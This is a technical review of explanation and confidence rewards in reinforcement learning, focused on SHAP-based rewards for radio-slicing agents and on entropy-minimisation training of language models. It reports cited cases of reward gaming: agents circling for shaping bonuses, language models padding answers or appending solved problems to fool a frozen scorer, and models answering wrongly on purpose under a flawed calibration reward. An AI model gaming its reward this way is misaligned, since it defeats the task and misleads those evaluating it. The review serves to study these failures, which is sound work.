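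This score is a doubtful measure of explainability. A network that ignored its inputs and always predicted a value within the range would score 100 per cent. If an explanation correctly identifies the features that matter, setting them to zero should often change the prediction, which lowers the score. The printed formula also accepts every number, because it only requires a prediction to be above the lower limit or below the upper one. Roy and colleagues presumably required both.

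In a companion paper, *Explanation-Guided Fair Federated Learning for Transparent 6G RAN Slicing*, Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2023) made the performance measure a constraint. They trained networks to predict when a base station would drop traffic, and required the networks to catch at least 82 to 85 per cent of the real cases, depending on the service. They also added an explanation term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This term measures how far a prediction moves when the program hides the input's least important feature, so it penalises networks that depend on features with low attributions. They left both parts of the loss unweighted to make them equally important, but the balance still depends on their sizes, because the explanation term can't exceed 0.69 with natural logarithms and the prediction loss has no upper limit.

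The equivalent for an agent would be to maximise the explanation score subject to a minimum task return. This would suit a network operator whose contracts specify the acceptable delay, because the operator could set the minimum from those contracts and would not need to decide how much task return to trade for a better explanation score.

### Keeping the two rewards separate

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a vector with one component for each objective. Here the vector would be (r, R), and an agent could learn separate Q-values for the task and the explanation. The program would then search for a set of policies in which any policy that is worse than another on one objective is better on the other. A person would compare their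 trade-offs and choose one.

Actions A, B and C all belong in such a set because switching from any of them to another improves one reward and worsens the other. The third action from the first example, with no task reward and an explanation reward of 21.3, also belongs in the set, but an engineer who saw it beside the others would reject it immediately.

The simplest way to approximate the set is to train one agent for each of many weights. This takes a lot of computation when every run includes SHAP calculations, and it can't find C, because no weight makes C the best action. Other multi-objective methods can find such policies, but they must track many candidates. Neither the base-station study nor Adeogun's factory study approximated the set. Both report results for only one way of adding the rewards, so readers can't see what other trade-offs were available.

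### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Research on reward shaping usually aims instead to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Added rewards can easily fail at this. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

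Klassen reduces the problem to a short path on which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each forward move is meant to guide the agent to the goal. But moving forward and then back now gives a total reward of 3 − 2 = 1, so without discounting the agent does best to go back and forth forever. If each move back also carries an extra penalty of 3, the round trip totals −2, as it did originally, and the agent has no reason to repeat it.

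Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this remedy. Let the potential Φ be any function that gives a number to each state. If the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

then the policies that are optimal with the added reward are exactly those that were optimal without it. They also proved a converse. Unless one makes further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward is safe, because for any other form there is some task in which it makes the agent learn a worse policy.

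The first part holds because the added terms cancel along a path. Over three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent gains a potential when it arrives in a state and loses it again when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain after any number of steps, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The first is the same for every policy, because the agent doesn't choose its starting state. The last shrinks to zero in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the task can end, the designers have to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states. The potentials then change every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies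 stays the same.

An inverse-entropy reward is not generally potential-based. In the choice between A and B, both actions start in the same state s and end the task, so a potential-based reward would be −Φ(s) for both, but their explanation rewards are 0.91 and 2.16. Also, without discounting, potential-based rewards around a loop add up to zero, whereas inverse-entropy rewards are always positive, so their total grows each time the agent goes round.

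Designers could make an explanation reward potential-based by using a state's explanation score as its potential. With Φ(s) = μR(s), the agent gains reward when it moves to a state where its decision is easier to explain and loses reward when it moves away. But if the scores stay fixed, the theorem applies, and the agent has no lasting incentive to choose B over A. The explanation reward can help the agent learn faster, but because it leaves the best policy unchanged, it can't make a fully trained agent give up task reward for decisions that depend on fewer inputs.

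Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but it can change the attributions for that policy's Q-values. It lowers every Q-value in a state by Φ(s). If the potential is −10x₁, every Q-value rises by 10x₁, the same change that lowered the attribution entropy in the first section's example. Here ordinary training would not correct the higher Q-values, because they match the returns the agent now receives.

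Several later methods aim to make other kinds of added reward safe. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts a complex bonus into potential-based form. In effect, the agent receives the bonus during an episode and has it subtracted at the end. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look as good as the best one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reports that this second method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus in the difficult video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections failed. In the choice between A and B, it would cut B's bonus until A was the better action again, so it is unsuitable when designers want the agent to choose B.

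### The incentive to prolong an episode

With L features, the inverse-entropy reward is always at least 1/ln L, so the agent receives a positive reward at every step, even when its decisions depend equally on all features. If the agent can end the task, it stops receiving this reward when it finishes.

A constant reward of b per step over an endless episode is worth b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ is 0.99. Suppose finishing a task gives a reward of 50, the weight μ is 1 and the explanation reward is 0.91 per step, including the last. If the agent waits one step, it loses 1 per cent of the 50, which is 0.50, and gains another explanation reward worth 0.90 after discounting. The same is true at every later step, so the agent does best never to finish. With these values, this holds whenever the reward for finishing is less than about 90.

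An agent that divides radio capacity probably can't decide when its episode ends, so the base-station study may not have this problem. It matters more when completing the task ends the episode, as when a robot delivers a parcel or an agent wins a game. Such an agent could earn a high composite reward, and even a high average explanation reward, without completing its task, and researchers who report only the composite reward would miss this.

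A penalty equal to the attribution entropy would create the opposite incentive, because the agent would lose reward at nearly every step and could gain by ending the episode early, for instance by crashing. Subtracting a running average from the explanation reward reduces both incentives, because a typical step then earns about zero. For a constant reward b, potential-based shaping gives an exact correction. In an endless task, b is potential-based with Φ = −b/(1 − γ) in every state. When the task can end, the potential of the final state must be zero, so the formula gives b/(1 − γ) for the last step. With b = 0.91 and γ = 0.99, the agent would receive 91 on finishing, which makes up for the explanation rewards it would have earned by continuing.

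### A moving target

Unlike the task reward, the explanation reward changes whenever training changes the network's attributions. Even if the program gave this reward for each decision, the same action in the same state could receive 0.91 early in training and 2.16 a few thousand updates later. The agent's Q-values would estimate a quantity that changes as the agent learns. The targets in deep Q-learning already shift during training because they depend on the network's own estimates, and an explanation reward would make them shift for a second reason.

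Combining the explanation reward with the task reward can create a feedback loop. If SHAP explains Q-values, a higher explanation reward in some states can make the Q-values vary more from state to state. The attributions then grow, and softmax turns larger attributions into more concentrated shares. This raises the explanation reward again, even if the agent's decisions have not become simpler.

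The theorem of Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential. An extension allows the potential to change over time, as long as each step uses the old state's potential at the time the agent leaves it and the new state's potential at the time the agent arrives. But Bahrpeyma warns that the best policy in the original task is not guaranteed to stay the same when the potential depends on the agent's own network or policy. In 2015 a group proposed turning arbitrary advice into a potential that the agent learns during training, and claimed that this would not change the best policy, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) showed that it could.

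Capping the explanation reward limits the damage. One bounded alternative to the inverse is

R = 1 − H/ln L,

where H is the attribution entropy. It is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 as one feature takes over. Action A then scores 0 and B scores 0.58, so the agent switches at a weight of about 1.7. The action with no task reward scores 0.96 instead of 21.3 and beats A only when μ is above 10. The new formula doesn't make the reward potential-based, though, and it still pays the agent for extra steps.

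Capping can even make a potential-based reward exploitable. Chowdhury and colleagues compute differences of potentials and then apply tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 and shrinks large changes more than small ones. Without discounting or other scaling, an agent gains 4 × tanh(0.5) ≈ 1.85 when the potential rises in four steps of 0.5, but loses only tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 when it falls back to the start in a single step. The agent gains about 0.88 on each loop, so it can collect reward by going in circles, as in the bicycle example. Applying tanh to the potential itself, before taking differences, avoids this.

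Designers can also normalise the explanation reward by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its recent spread. This keeps μ meaningful as the attributions grow or shrink. However, each decision's reward then depends on the decisions before it. If nearly all recent decisions have equally concentrated attributions, the spread becomes tiny, and dividing by it turns small errors in the SHAP values into large rewards.

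Annealing gradually reduces the weight on the explanation reward to zero, so this changing part of the reward is gone by the end of training. If learning then continues for long enough, the agent can settle on the best policy for the task reward. This requires the weight to reach zero, but in LAGEA it stops at ρ_min for steps that fail. Bahrpeyma points out that, for a potential-based reward, multiplying the whole potential difference by a changing weight w stops the potentials from cancelling across steps. The program has to multiply each potential by the weight at its own step, as in γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s), where w′ is the weight at the next step.

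The remaining remedy is to update the explainer more slowly than the agent. The program could run SHAP on the target network, which the base-station agents already have, or on a copy of the main network that it replaces every few thousand steps. Bahrpeyma suggests similar safeguards for potentials based on value estimates, but as design suggestions rather than established solutions. Between replacements, the reward for a given decision would stay the same, apart from randomness in the background data, and the agent would have time to learn its value. After each replacement, the program would have to recompute the explanation rewards in the replay buffer, or the agent would learn from several versions of the reward at once. For the base-station agents, that means running SHAP on up to 20,000 records each time.

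## Does low entropy mean that the agent is certain?

An agent can be certain or uncertain in several ways, and attribution entropy doesn't measure any of them. A network engineer therefore can't read low attribution entropy as a sign that the agent knows what to do. Rezazadeh and colleagues, however, present attribution entropy as a way to "measure the confidence of DRL [deep reinforcement learning] decisions". They regard a decision as certain when a few features have most of the attribution, and they expect the explanation reward to make the agent less uncertain about its actions.

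### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

| Quantity | Calculated from | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution entropy | The features' shares in an explanation | A few features have most of the attribution |
| Policy entropy | The probabilities of the actions | One action is nearly certain |
| Spread of Q-values | The estimated returns of the actions | The agent rates all actions about equally |
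| Uncertainty about the return | The returns that could follow an action | The outcome is predictable |

The base-station agents have almost no policy entropy to reduce, because a trained deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Its policy entropy is zero even when the best two actions are nearly tied. The spread of its Q-values is more informative. If the best action has a Q-value of 10 and the next best has 2, the agent has a clear preference. That preference may still be wrong, because both values are estimates and the agent may have met similar states only a few times.

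A Q-value is also an average. An action that always returns 10 has the same Q-value as one that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability, so Q-values alone don't show which action is riskier. Some of the uncertainty about a return, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the environment. For example, traffic arrives at random, so the delay varies even under the best allocation. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the agent hasn't learned, such as how the network behaves at a traffic level that never occurred in training. More experience reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

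Adding the same term to every Q-value, as in the first section's example, can lower the attribution entropy without changing the agent's preferences.

### An undecided agent and a confident one

Suppose two agents each observe ten features and choose between radio bands A and B. Each agent's network outputs the log-odds z, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. When z is 0, both bands have a probability of 0.5. SHAP explains z, using a single state as the background data.

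The undecided agent uses only the interference on band A. In the background state, the band is quiet and z is 5, so the agent would choose A 99.3 per cent of the time. In the current state, interference lowers z to 0, so the agent chooses A 50 per cent of the time. SHAP attributes the whole change of −5 in z to the interference reading and none to the other nine features.

The confident agent uses all ten features. Its z is 0 in the background state, and in the current state each feature raises it by 0.46, to a total of 4.6. It chooses A with probability 0.99.

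| | Undecided agent | Confident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of band A | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Policy entropy | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Attribution entropy | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| Explanation reward | 2.90 | 0.43 |

The undecided agent has the highest possible policy entropy for two actions. Its explanation reward is still nearly seven times that of the confident agent, whose attribution entropy is the highest possible for ten features.

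The confident agent's evidence also justifies its confidence. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence each favour band A by odds of only 1.58 to 1. Together they favour it by 99 to 1. An agent that learned to ignore nine of them would have a simpler explanation, but it should be much less sure. When evidence accumulates this way, rewarding low attribution entropy works against justified certainty.

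An agent can also rely heavily on one feature before it has learned much. Rezazadeh and colleagues report that, early in training, the agent for urgent traffic gave little capacity to users with a weak signal, and signal quality had a SHAP value of −4.32. After 500 episodes, the agent relied mainly on traffic, with a SHAP value of 3.5. The strongest single attribution came from the agent with the least experience, although these two values don't determine the entropies.

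If SHAP explained the probability of band A instead of its log-odds, the undecided agent's only nonzero attribution would be −0.49. Softmax is sensitive to the size of the attributions, so their entropy would be 2.29 instead of 0.34. The same decision would therefore count as certain when SHAP explains the log-odds and uncertain when it explains the probability. This matters for agents like Adeogun's, whose policies consist of probabilities.

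### Attribution entropy as complexity

Attribution entropy measures how many features share the credit for an output. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features, which is 1.4 for the undecided agent and 10 for the confident one. A low value means that naming one or two features is enough to summarise the explanation.

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura proposed a very similar measure called complexity. They divide the size of each attribution by the total and take the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, without softmax. By their formula, the undecided agent's explanation has a complexity of 0 and the confident agent's has 2.30. They treat low complexity as one desirable property of an explanation, alongside faithfulness and low sensitivity to small changes in the input, so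 a simple explanation can still be a poor one. They also look for simpler explanations of a given model, whereas an explanation reward changes the model.

"Complexity" describes the explanation reward better than "uncertainty" does. A designer may well want agents with simple explanations, although whether people understand such agents better is a separate question. A simple explanation doesn't imply that an agent is surer of its actions, or that it has better reason to be.

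### Using Shapley values to explain certainty

Shapley values can explain an agent's certainty if the payoff they divide is a measure of uncertainty. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this purpose in *EXPOSURE*. With this payoff, a positive value means that seeing the feature makes the agent more certain.

They measure uncertainty about the return by its variance and split the variance into two parts. Let G be the return, o_C the features that are visible, and O the full observation. For an action a,

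Var(G | o_C, a) = Var(Q(O, a) | o_C) + E[Var(G | O, a) | o_C].

The first term on the right is observational uncertainty, which comes from missing features and falls to zero once the agent sees everything. The other term is inherent uncertainty, which remains even then, for instance because an opponent moves at random.

For example, suppose an action either wins (a return of 1) or loses (a return of 0), and a single feature is equally likely to be "high" or "low". The action wins with probability 0.9 if the feature is high and 0.3 if it is low. If the feature is unknown, the probability of winning is 0.6 and the variance of the return is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The observational part of this variance is the variance of 0.9 and 0.3, which is 0.09. The inherent part is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

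Suppose the agent sees that the feature is "low". The observational part of the variance disappears, so the feature's Shapley value for that part is 0.09. But the inherent part rises from 0.15 to 0.21, so the feature's Shapley value for that part is −0.06. Seeing the feature therefore reduces the total variance by only 0.03. The reduction would have been 0.15 if the feature had been "high". The agent can thus learn a great deal from a feature and still be nearly as unsure of the outcome as before.

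Farhadyar and colleagues also explain belief entropy, the Shannon entropy of the missing features given the visible ones. In the example, the belief entropy is 0.69 before the agent sees the feature. If both values gave the same chance of winning, the belief entropy would still be 0.69, but the observational uncertainty would be zero. Belief entropy includes everything the agent doesn't know about its situation, even what doesn't affect the return.

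Shapley calculations often rely on a separate network to predict the agent's output from incomplete observations, so the explanations describe that network instead of the agent. Farhadyar and colleagues use one network for both acting and explaining. An encoder turns the visible features into a belief, which is a probability distribution over compact descriptions of the whole situation. A second part of the network predicts the mean and variance of the return from this belief, and a third fills in the missing features. During training, the program hides random subsets of features and adjusts the encoder so that its belief stays close to the one it forms from the full observation. To estimate observational uncertainty, the program fills in the missing features many times and measures how much the Q-value varies.

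They tested the agent in tic-tac-toe, with nine features, and in a four-by-four version of Minesweeper, with 16 features and three mines. Both games are small enough to calculate exact Shapley values. They compared how the agent's explanations ranked the features with how the exact values ranked them, where a correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. For observational uncertainty in tic-tac-toe, the correlation was 0.64 against a random opponent and 0.42 against a mostly skilled one. The best alternative method reached 0.53 and 0.23. Across the games, correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.85 for inherent uncertainty and from 0.56 to 0.76 for belief entropy.

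On one tic-tac-toe board, the opponent's weak move on the top edge reduced inherent uncertainty the most. The agent's own mark on the bottom edge increased observational uncertainty because it made a draw more likely. A list of attributions for the expected return would not show either effect.

The explanations did not reduce the agent's performance in these games. It won 75.5 per cent of its Minesweeper games, compared with 49.5 per cent for a similar agent without the belief and 87.9 per cent for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, it performed about as well as the alternatives. Its network had about four times as many parameters as the similar agent's, but Farhadyar and colleagues report that enlarging the smaller network did not close the gap.

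The method doesn't cover epistemic uncertainty. If an agent has learned the wrong variance, the explanation will describe that wrong variance. A good ranking of features doesn't show that the predicted variances are the right size. For larger games, Farhadyar and colleagues suggest FastSVERL, an approximation by Beechey and Şimşek.

Farhadyar and colleagues use these values only to explain the agent. Using them as a reward would encourage the agent to choose actions with predictable outcomes, even bad ones. For example, it could favor an allocation that always misses the delay target, because that outcome has no variance.

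### Why many agents earn reward for being uncertain

Much of reinforcement learning rewards the opposite of certainty. In maximum-entropy methods, of which soft actor-critic (Haarnoja and colleagues, 2018) is the best known, the agent maximises the expected total of

r + αH,

where r is the task reward, H is the policy entropy in the current state and α is a positive weight. The extra term keeps the agent trying different actions, so that it can discover that one of them is better than it thought.

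If an agent makes a single choice between actions worth 10 and 9, the best policy chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time when α = 1 and more than 99.9 per cent of the time when α = 0.1. Designers can therefore start with a high α while the agent's estimates are poor and lower it as the estimates improve.

Changing the sign of α gives a reward for certainty. With α = −1, the best policy is always to choose the action worth 10, but the agent may never find it. If the agent chooses that action with probability p, a small increase in p changes the objective at a rate of

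1 + ln[p/(1 − p)].

This is negative when p is below 0.27. An agent that starts with a 20 per cent chance of taking the better action therefore gains more by becoming surer of the worse one, and training pushes it towards always taking the worse action, which earns 9. A reward for certainty strengthens the agent's existing preference unless the task reward is large enough to overcome it.

Adeogun's agents can meet their aims of low attribution entropy and high policy entropy together, because the first is measured over inputs and the second over actions. Suppose an agent looks only at the interference on each band, picks the quietest band and chooses one of the six possible pairs of devices at random. Its policy entropy is ln 6, or 1.79, and the maximum for 18 actions is 2.89. Its attribution entropy can still be low, because only three of its 13 inputs receive any attribution.

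High policy entropy and low attribution entropy conflict at the extreme. An agent that chooses among all 18 actions with equal probability, whatever it observes, has the highest policy entropy. None of its inputs has any effect, so every SHAP value is zero, and softmax turns the 13 zeros into equal shares. This maximizes attribution entropy and minimizes the explanation reward. A moderate policy-entropy bonus avoids this because the task reward still encourages the agent to respond to its inputs.

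### Language models that earn reward for confidence

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities it computes. It is therefore a policy, and researchers can reward it for low policy entropy. Several groups have done so since 2025, mostly with models of under ten billion parameters. These experiments reward confidence rather than explanations, since the reward calculation doesn't use attributions, but they show what happens when a model can earn reward by changing its own probabilities.

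In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason without the usual reward for correct answers. The model, a Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, wrote four solutions to each of 35,000 maths problems. The only reward for a solution was the negative of the entropy summed over its tokens. The model's average score on five maths tests rose from 24.9 to 42.9 per cent, while two standard methods that used correct answers reached 42.1 and 43.9 per cent.

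Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, tried a similar reward on six models and five benchmarks. On all but one benchmark, they trained each model on the test questions, without the answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 11 to 27 per cent on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its average over the five benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 57.7 per cent. However, a random reward raised the average to 52.8 per cent, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on confidence.

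In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 7,500 maths problems, using self-certainty as the reward. Self-certainty is large when the model's probabilities are far from uniform, and it has no upper limit, unlike negative entropy, which cannot rise above zero. Training with correct answers helped slightly more on maths, but self-certainty helped more on programming, which was not part of either form of training. Self-certainty raised the score on one programming test from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent, while training with correct answers lowered it to 8.5 per cent.

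*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* uses semantic entropy, which is low when a model's answers to the same question agree in meaning. The paper reports a similar improvement on maths.

| Study | Model | Test | Before | After | Trained with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B | Five maths tests | 24.9% | 42.9% | 42.1–43.9% |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% | – |
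| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B Base | Maths benchmarks | 33.7% | 51.6% | – |

These gains depend on the model. When Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the same way, its score on the MATH test rose only from 40.6 to 41.0 per cent, and its score on another maths test fell from 22.4 to 19.1 per cent. Training with correct answers raised the MATH score to 52.0 per cent. The reward also made almost no difference to how well a Qwen2.5 model predicted individual people's values, a task in which the model's confidence is a poor guide to the truth.

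The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions under which minimising entropy is informative. The model must already assign a useful amount of probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the task. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) compares Llama and Qwen models and likewise concludes that a model's initial reasoning ability largely determines whether such training succeeds.

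### Why the gains turn into losses

Longer training tends to reverse the improvement. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen models with three confidence rewards and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three reduce policy entropy. Most models improved for about 20 training steps and then declined, some to below their starting level. The table below shows Qwen2.5-3B's results on about 500 maths problems.

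| Training steps | Right answers | Right answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261 right answers and 235 wrong ones.)

After 20 training steps, the model found two fewer correct answers, but an automatic grader that required the right format would have recorded 28 more, because the model had learned to present its answers properly. With further training, it found 28 fewer correct answers than after step 20. During training, the models also used fewer words such as "but", "wait" and "because". Zhang and colleagues argue that these words occur where a model is unsure and considers another line of reasoning. A reward for low entropy discourages them, which at first stops the model from rambling and later stops it from checking its work.

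Formatting doesn't explain all the gains in the other studies. When Prabhudesai and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only for using the right format, it scored 15.6 per cent on the AIME problems, compared with 27 per cent under their own reward. Models that start out confident may have less to gain, though. Zhang and colleagues mixed the parameters of a base model with those of a version trained to follow instructions. The mixtures with high initial entropy improved a lot, while those with low initial entropy hardly improved.

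He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the rise and fall mathematically. They start with a reward for agreeing with the most common of the model's own answers. Let p be the probability of that answer. If training maximised the reward fully while a penalty of strength β held the model near its current state, the probability would become

p′ = pe^(1/β) / [pe^(1/β) + 1 − p].

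With β = 1, the probability of an answer that starts at 40 per cent rises to 64, then 83, then 93 per cent. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula contains no term for whether the answer is right, so training raises the probability of whichever answer was most likely at the start. He and colleagues extend the argument to rewards for low entropy. When they trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, its answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, the answer that was already most likely became more probable.

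They also compared five confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a larger set of about 17,000 problems. Accuracy eventually fell with nearly every setting they tried, and even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. They examined the reward for agreement more closely and found that it kept rising as accuracy fell.

The models exploited different rewards in different ways. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token shrinks that product, so the model wrote answers that were too short. Two other rewards averaged over the tokens, and the model padded its answers with repetitions. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 predictable ones halves the average without improving the solution.

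In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a frozen copy of the original model scored how confident the answers were. After about 100 steps, the model learned to append an easy problem it had already solved to its answers, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model was the scorer. A similar problem could happen if the explainer is frozen to make an explanation reward more stable, as the previous section suggested, because a fixed scorer gives the agent time to find its weaknesses. However, updating the scorer didn't prevent the decline in the longer runs by He and colleagues.

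The studies disagree partly because their models were trained for different lengths of time and on different amounts of data. Agarwal and colleagues used results on a validation set to decide when to stop training, so their scores don't show what would have happened with more training. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on as few as 30 problems at a time, and He and colleagues found that small datasets can prevent collapse. A confidence reward can therefore be useful for briefly adjusting a capable model, but these experiments give little reason to rely on it for long training.

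An explanation reward is normally combined with a task reward, but most of these experiments had no task reward. Several newer methods for language models also reward correct answers and use entropy only to guide training, for example by selecting data. These methods are closer to a composite reward, and the survey on large reasoning models puts them in a separate group because their reward still comes from correctness.

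Designers who want an agent's confidence to be meaningful can reward calibration instead. When a calibrated model states a confidence of 70 per cent, it is right 70 per cent of the time. But Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) show in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that a badly designed calibration reward can lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose.

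Suppose a model states a confidence c and loses (1 − c)² if its answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If its answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, stating 0.6 minimises its average loss, at 0.24. But it can avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Adding a reward of 1 for each right answer removes this incentive, because the first strategy then scores 0.36 on average, while the second still scores zero. Tan and colleagues give methods for constructing rewards that models can't exploit in this way. For an agent that divides radio capacity, the equivalent would be to compare its predicted delay with the actual delay, which requires no attributions.

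## What did the experiments find, and did explainability cost performance?

In the radio experiments, agents with an explanation reward performed about as well as the alternatives, or better. In two simulations of a base station, the typical delay of urgent traffic fell by about half. A trading agent with a loosely related penalty earned less than half as much as an ordinary one, though its returns were steadier. None of these experiments can show that the added reward or penalty caused the differences, because they lack the controls needed to separate its effect from chance. The radio studies also don't compare how explainable the agents were with and without the reward.

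### Lower delay in a simulated base station

Rezazadeh and colleagues trained some agents with the task reward alone and others with the composite reward, all in the same simulator. Traffic arrived at random around a fixed average, and signal quality fluctuated around 25 decibels. *SliceOps* repeated the comparison with the same services, capacity, delay limits, network size and learning rate.

| | First study: task reward only | First study: composite reward | *SliceOps*: task reward only | *SliceOps*: composite reward |
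|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay of urgent traffic | 3.5 ms | 1.9 ms | 3.75 ms | 1.5 ms |
| Highest share of machine traffic dropped, excluding outliers | 7.9% | 5.2% | 11.7% | 4.8% |
| Median time per training episode | – | – | 6 s | 16 s |

Urgent traffic tolerates a delay of up to 10 milliseconds, so the typical delay was acceptable with either reward. An operator would care more about how often the delay exceeded 10 milliseconds, which the median doesn't measure. The delays in the first study also come from the training period, so an agent that learned sooner would have a lower median even if both agents ended up equally good.

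Rezazadeh and colleagues report a different headline result for each service: faster learning for mobile broadband, lower delay for urgent traffic and fewer losses for connected machines. The three services share 100 blocks, so the delay for urgent traffic may have fallen because broadband got fewer blocks. Neither paper gives the number of blocks each agent used or the delays of the other two services, which would help to settle this.

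Another reason the learning curves are hard to compare is that they show average reward, and the composite reward includes a bonus that the ordinary agent can't earn. If μ were 1, the bonus would add at least 0.91 per step, so the composite curve would be higher even if both agents made the same allocations. Rezazadeh and colleagues don't say whether they removed the bonus before plotting.

They also don't report how many times they trained each agent. A neural network starts from random parameters and the agent explores at random, so two runs with the same reward can end differently. In the first study, Rezazadeh and colleagues regard a box plot of dropped traffic as proof of a difference, because the ordinary agent's median lies outside the other agent's box. But a box plot of one run shows only how dropped traffic varied within that run, not how much the result would change if the agent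 were retrained with different random numbers.

The two papers give a rough idea of that variation. The ordinary agents should have performed alike in both, yet their highest share of dropped traffic was 7.9 per cent in one and 11.7 per cent in the other. That 3.8-point gap is larger than the 2.7 points attributed to the explanation reward in the first study. The delay result looks more reliable. The ordinary agents' median delays differ by only 0.25 milliseconds between the papers, while the composite reward lowered the median by 1.6 milliseconds in one and 2.25 in the other. However, both results come from the same research group and simulator, and undocumented differences between the set-ups may also have contributed to the differences between the papers.

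### The cost in computing time

The explanation reward made training in *SliceOps* much slower once SHAP was running. Before that, while the agents were filling their replay buffers, episodes took 2.5 to 3 seconds with either reward.

Rezazadeh and colleagues argue that faster learning can make up for the longer episodes. The median episode took 16 seconds with the explanation reward and 6 seconds without it, so the agent with the reward would break even only if it learned in 37.5 per cent as many episodes as the ordinary agent. If the ordinary agent needed 400 episodes, which take 40 minutes, the other would have to finish learning in 150. The paper doesn't report how many episodes each agent needed. With equal computing time, the ordinary agent would get about 2.7 times as many episodes, and the extra practice might reduce the difference in delay.

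The extra computation is needed only during training. Afterwards, both agents have networks of the same size and choose actions equally fast, unless the operator wants a SHAP explanation with each decision. Li and colleagues likewise found that adding SHAP guidance to their training method made it need more computation.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues survey explainable agents for dividing network capacity in *Towards Transparent 6G AI-RAN*. They call the computing overhead "under-examined" and note that there are few standardised comparisons with ordinary agents on large, real platforms. They also suggest that interpretability and efficiency may be compatible, because a well-designed method can learn faster and keep network delay low. The only study they cite for this is the first base-station study, which doesn't report training time.

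Other literature cites the same result as an established finding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024), for example, summarises it as "superior performance" compared with ordinary deep reinforcement learning. Such citations add no evidence to the original simulations.

### A good agent without the right comparison

Adeogun's factory agents performed almost as well as an idealised scheduler. They trained for 3,000 episodes of 200 steps each and then ran for another 500 episodes. Adeogun measured how often a device missed so many transmissions in a row that its machine would stop, and compared this rate with the rate when frequency bands and devices were both chosen at random.

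With four devices per network, the agents reduced the probability of failure by 45.52 per cent. The idealised scheduler, which combined an existing algorithm for choosing bands with perfect knowledge of the network, reduced it by 46.67 per cent, so the agents had about 2 per cent more failures than the scheduler. Letting devices take turns was worse than choosing them at random, because a fixed order does not depend on which machine is closest to stopping.

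Adeogun also tested networks with two devices, both of which could transmit at every step, so the agents only had to choose a band. The agents reduced failures by 28.96 per cent, compared with about 29 per cent for the existing band-choosing algorithm.

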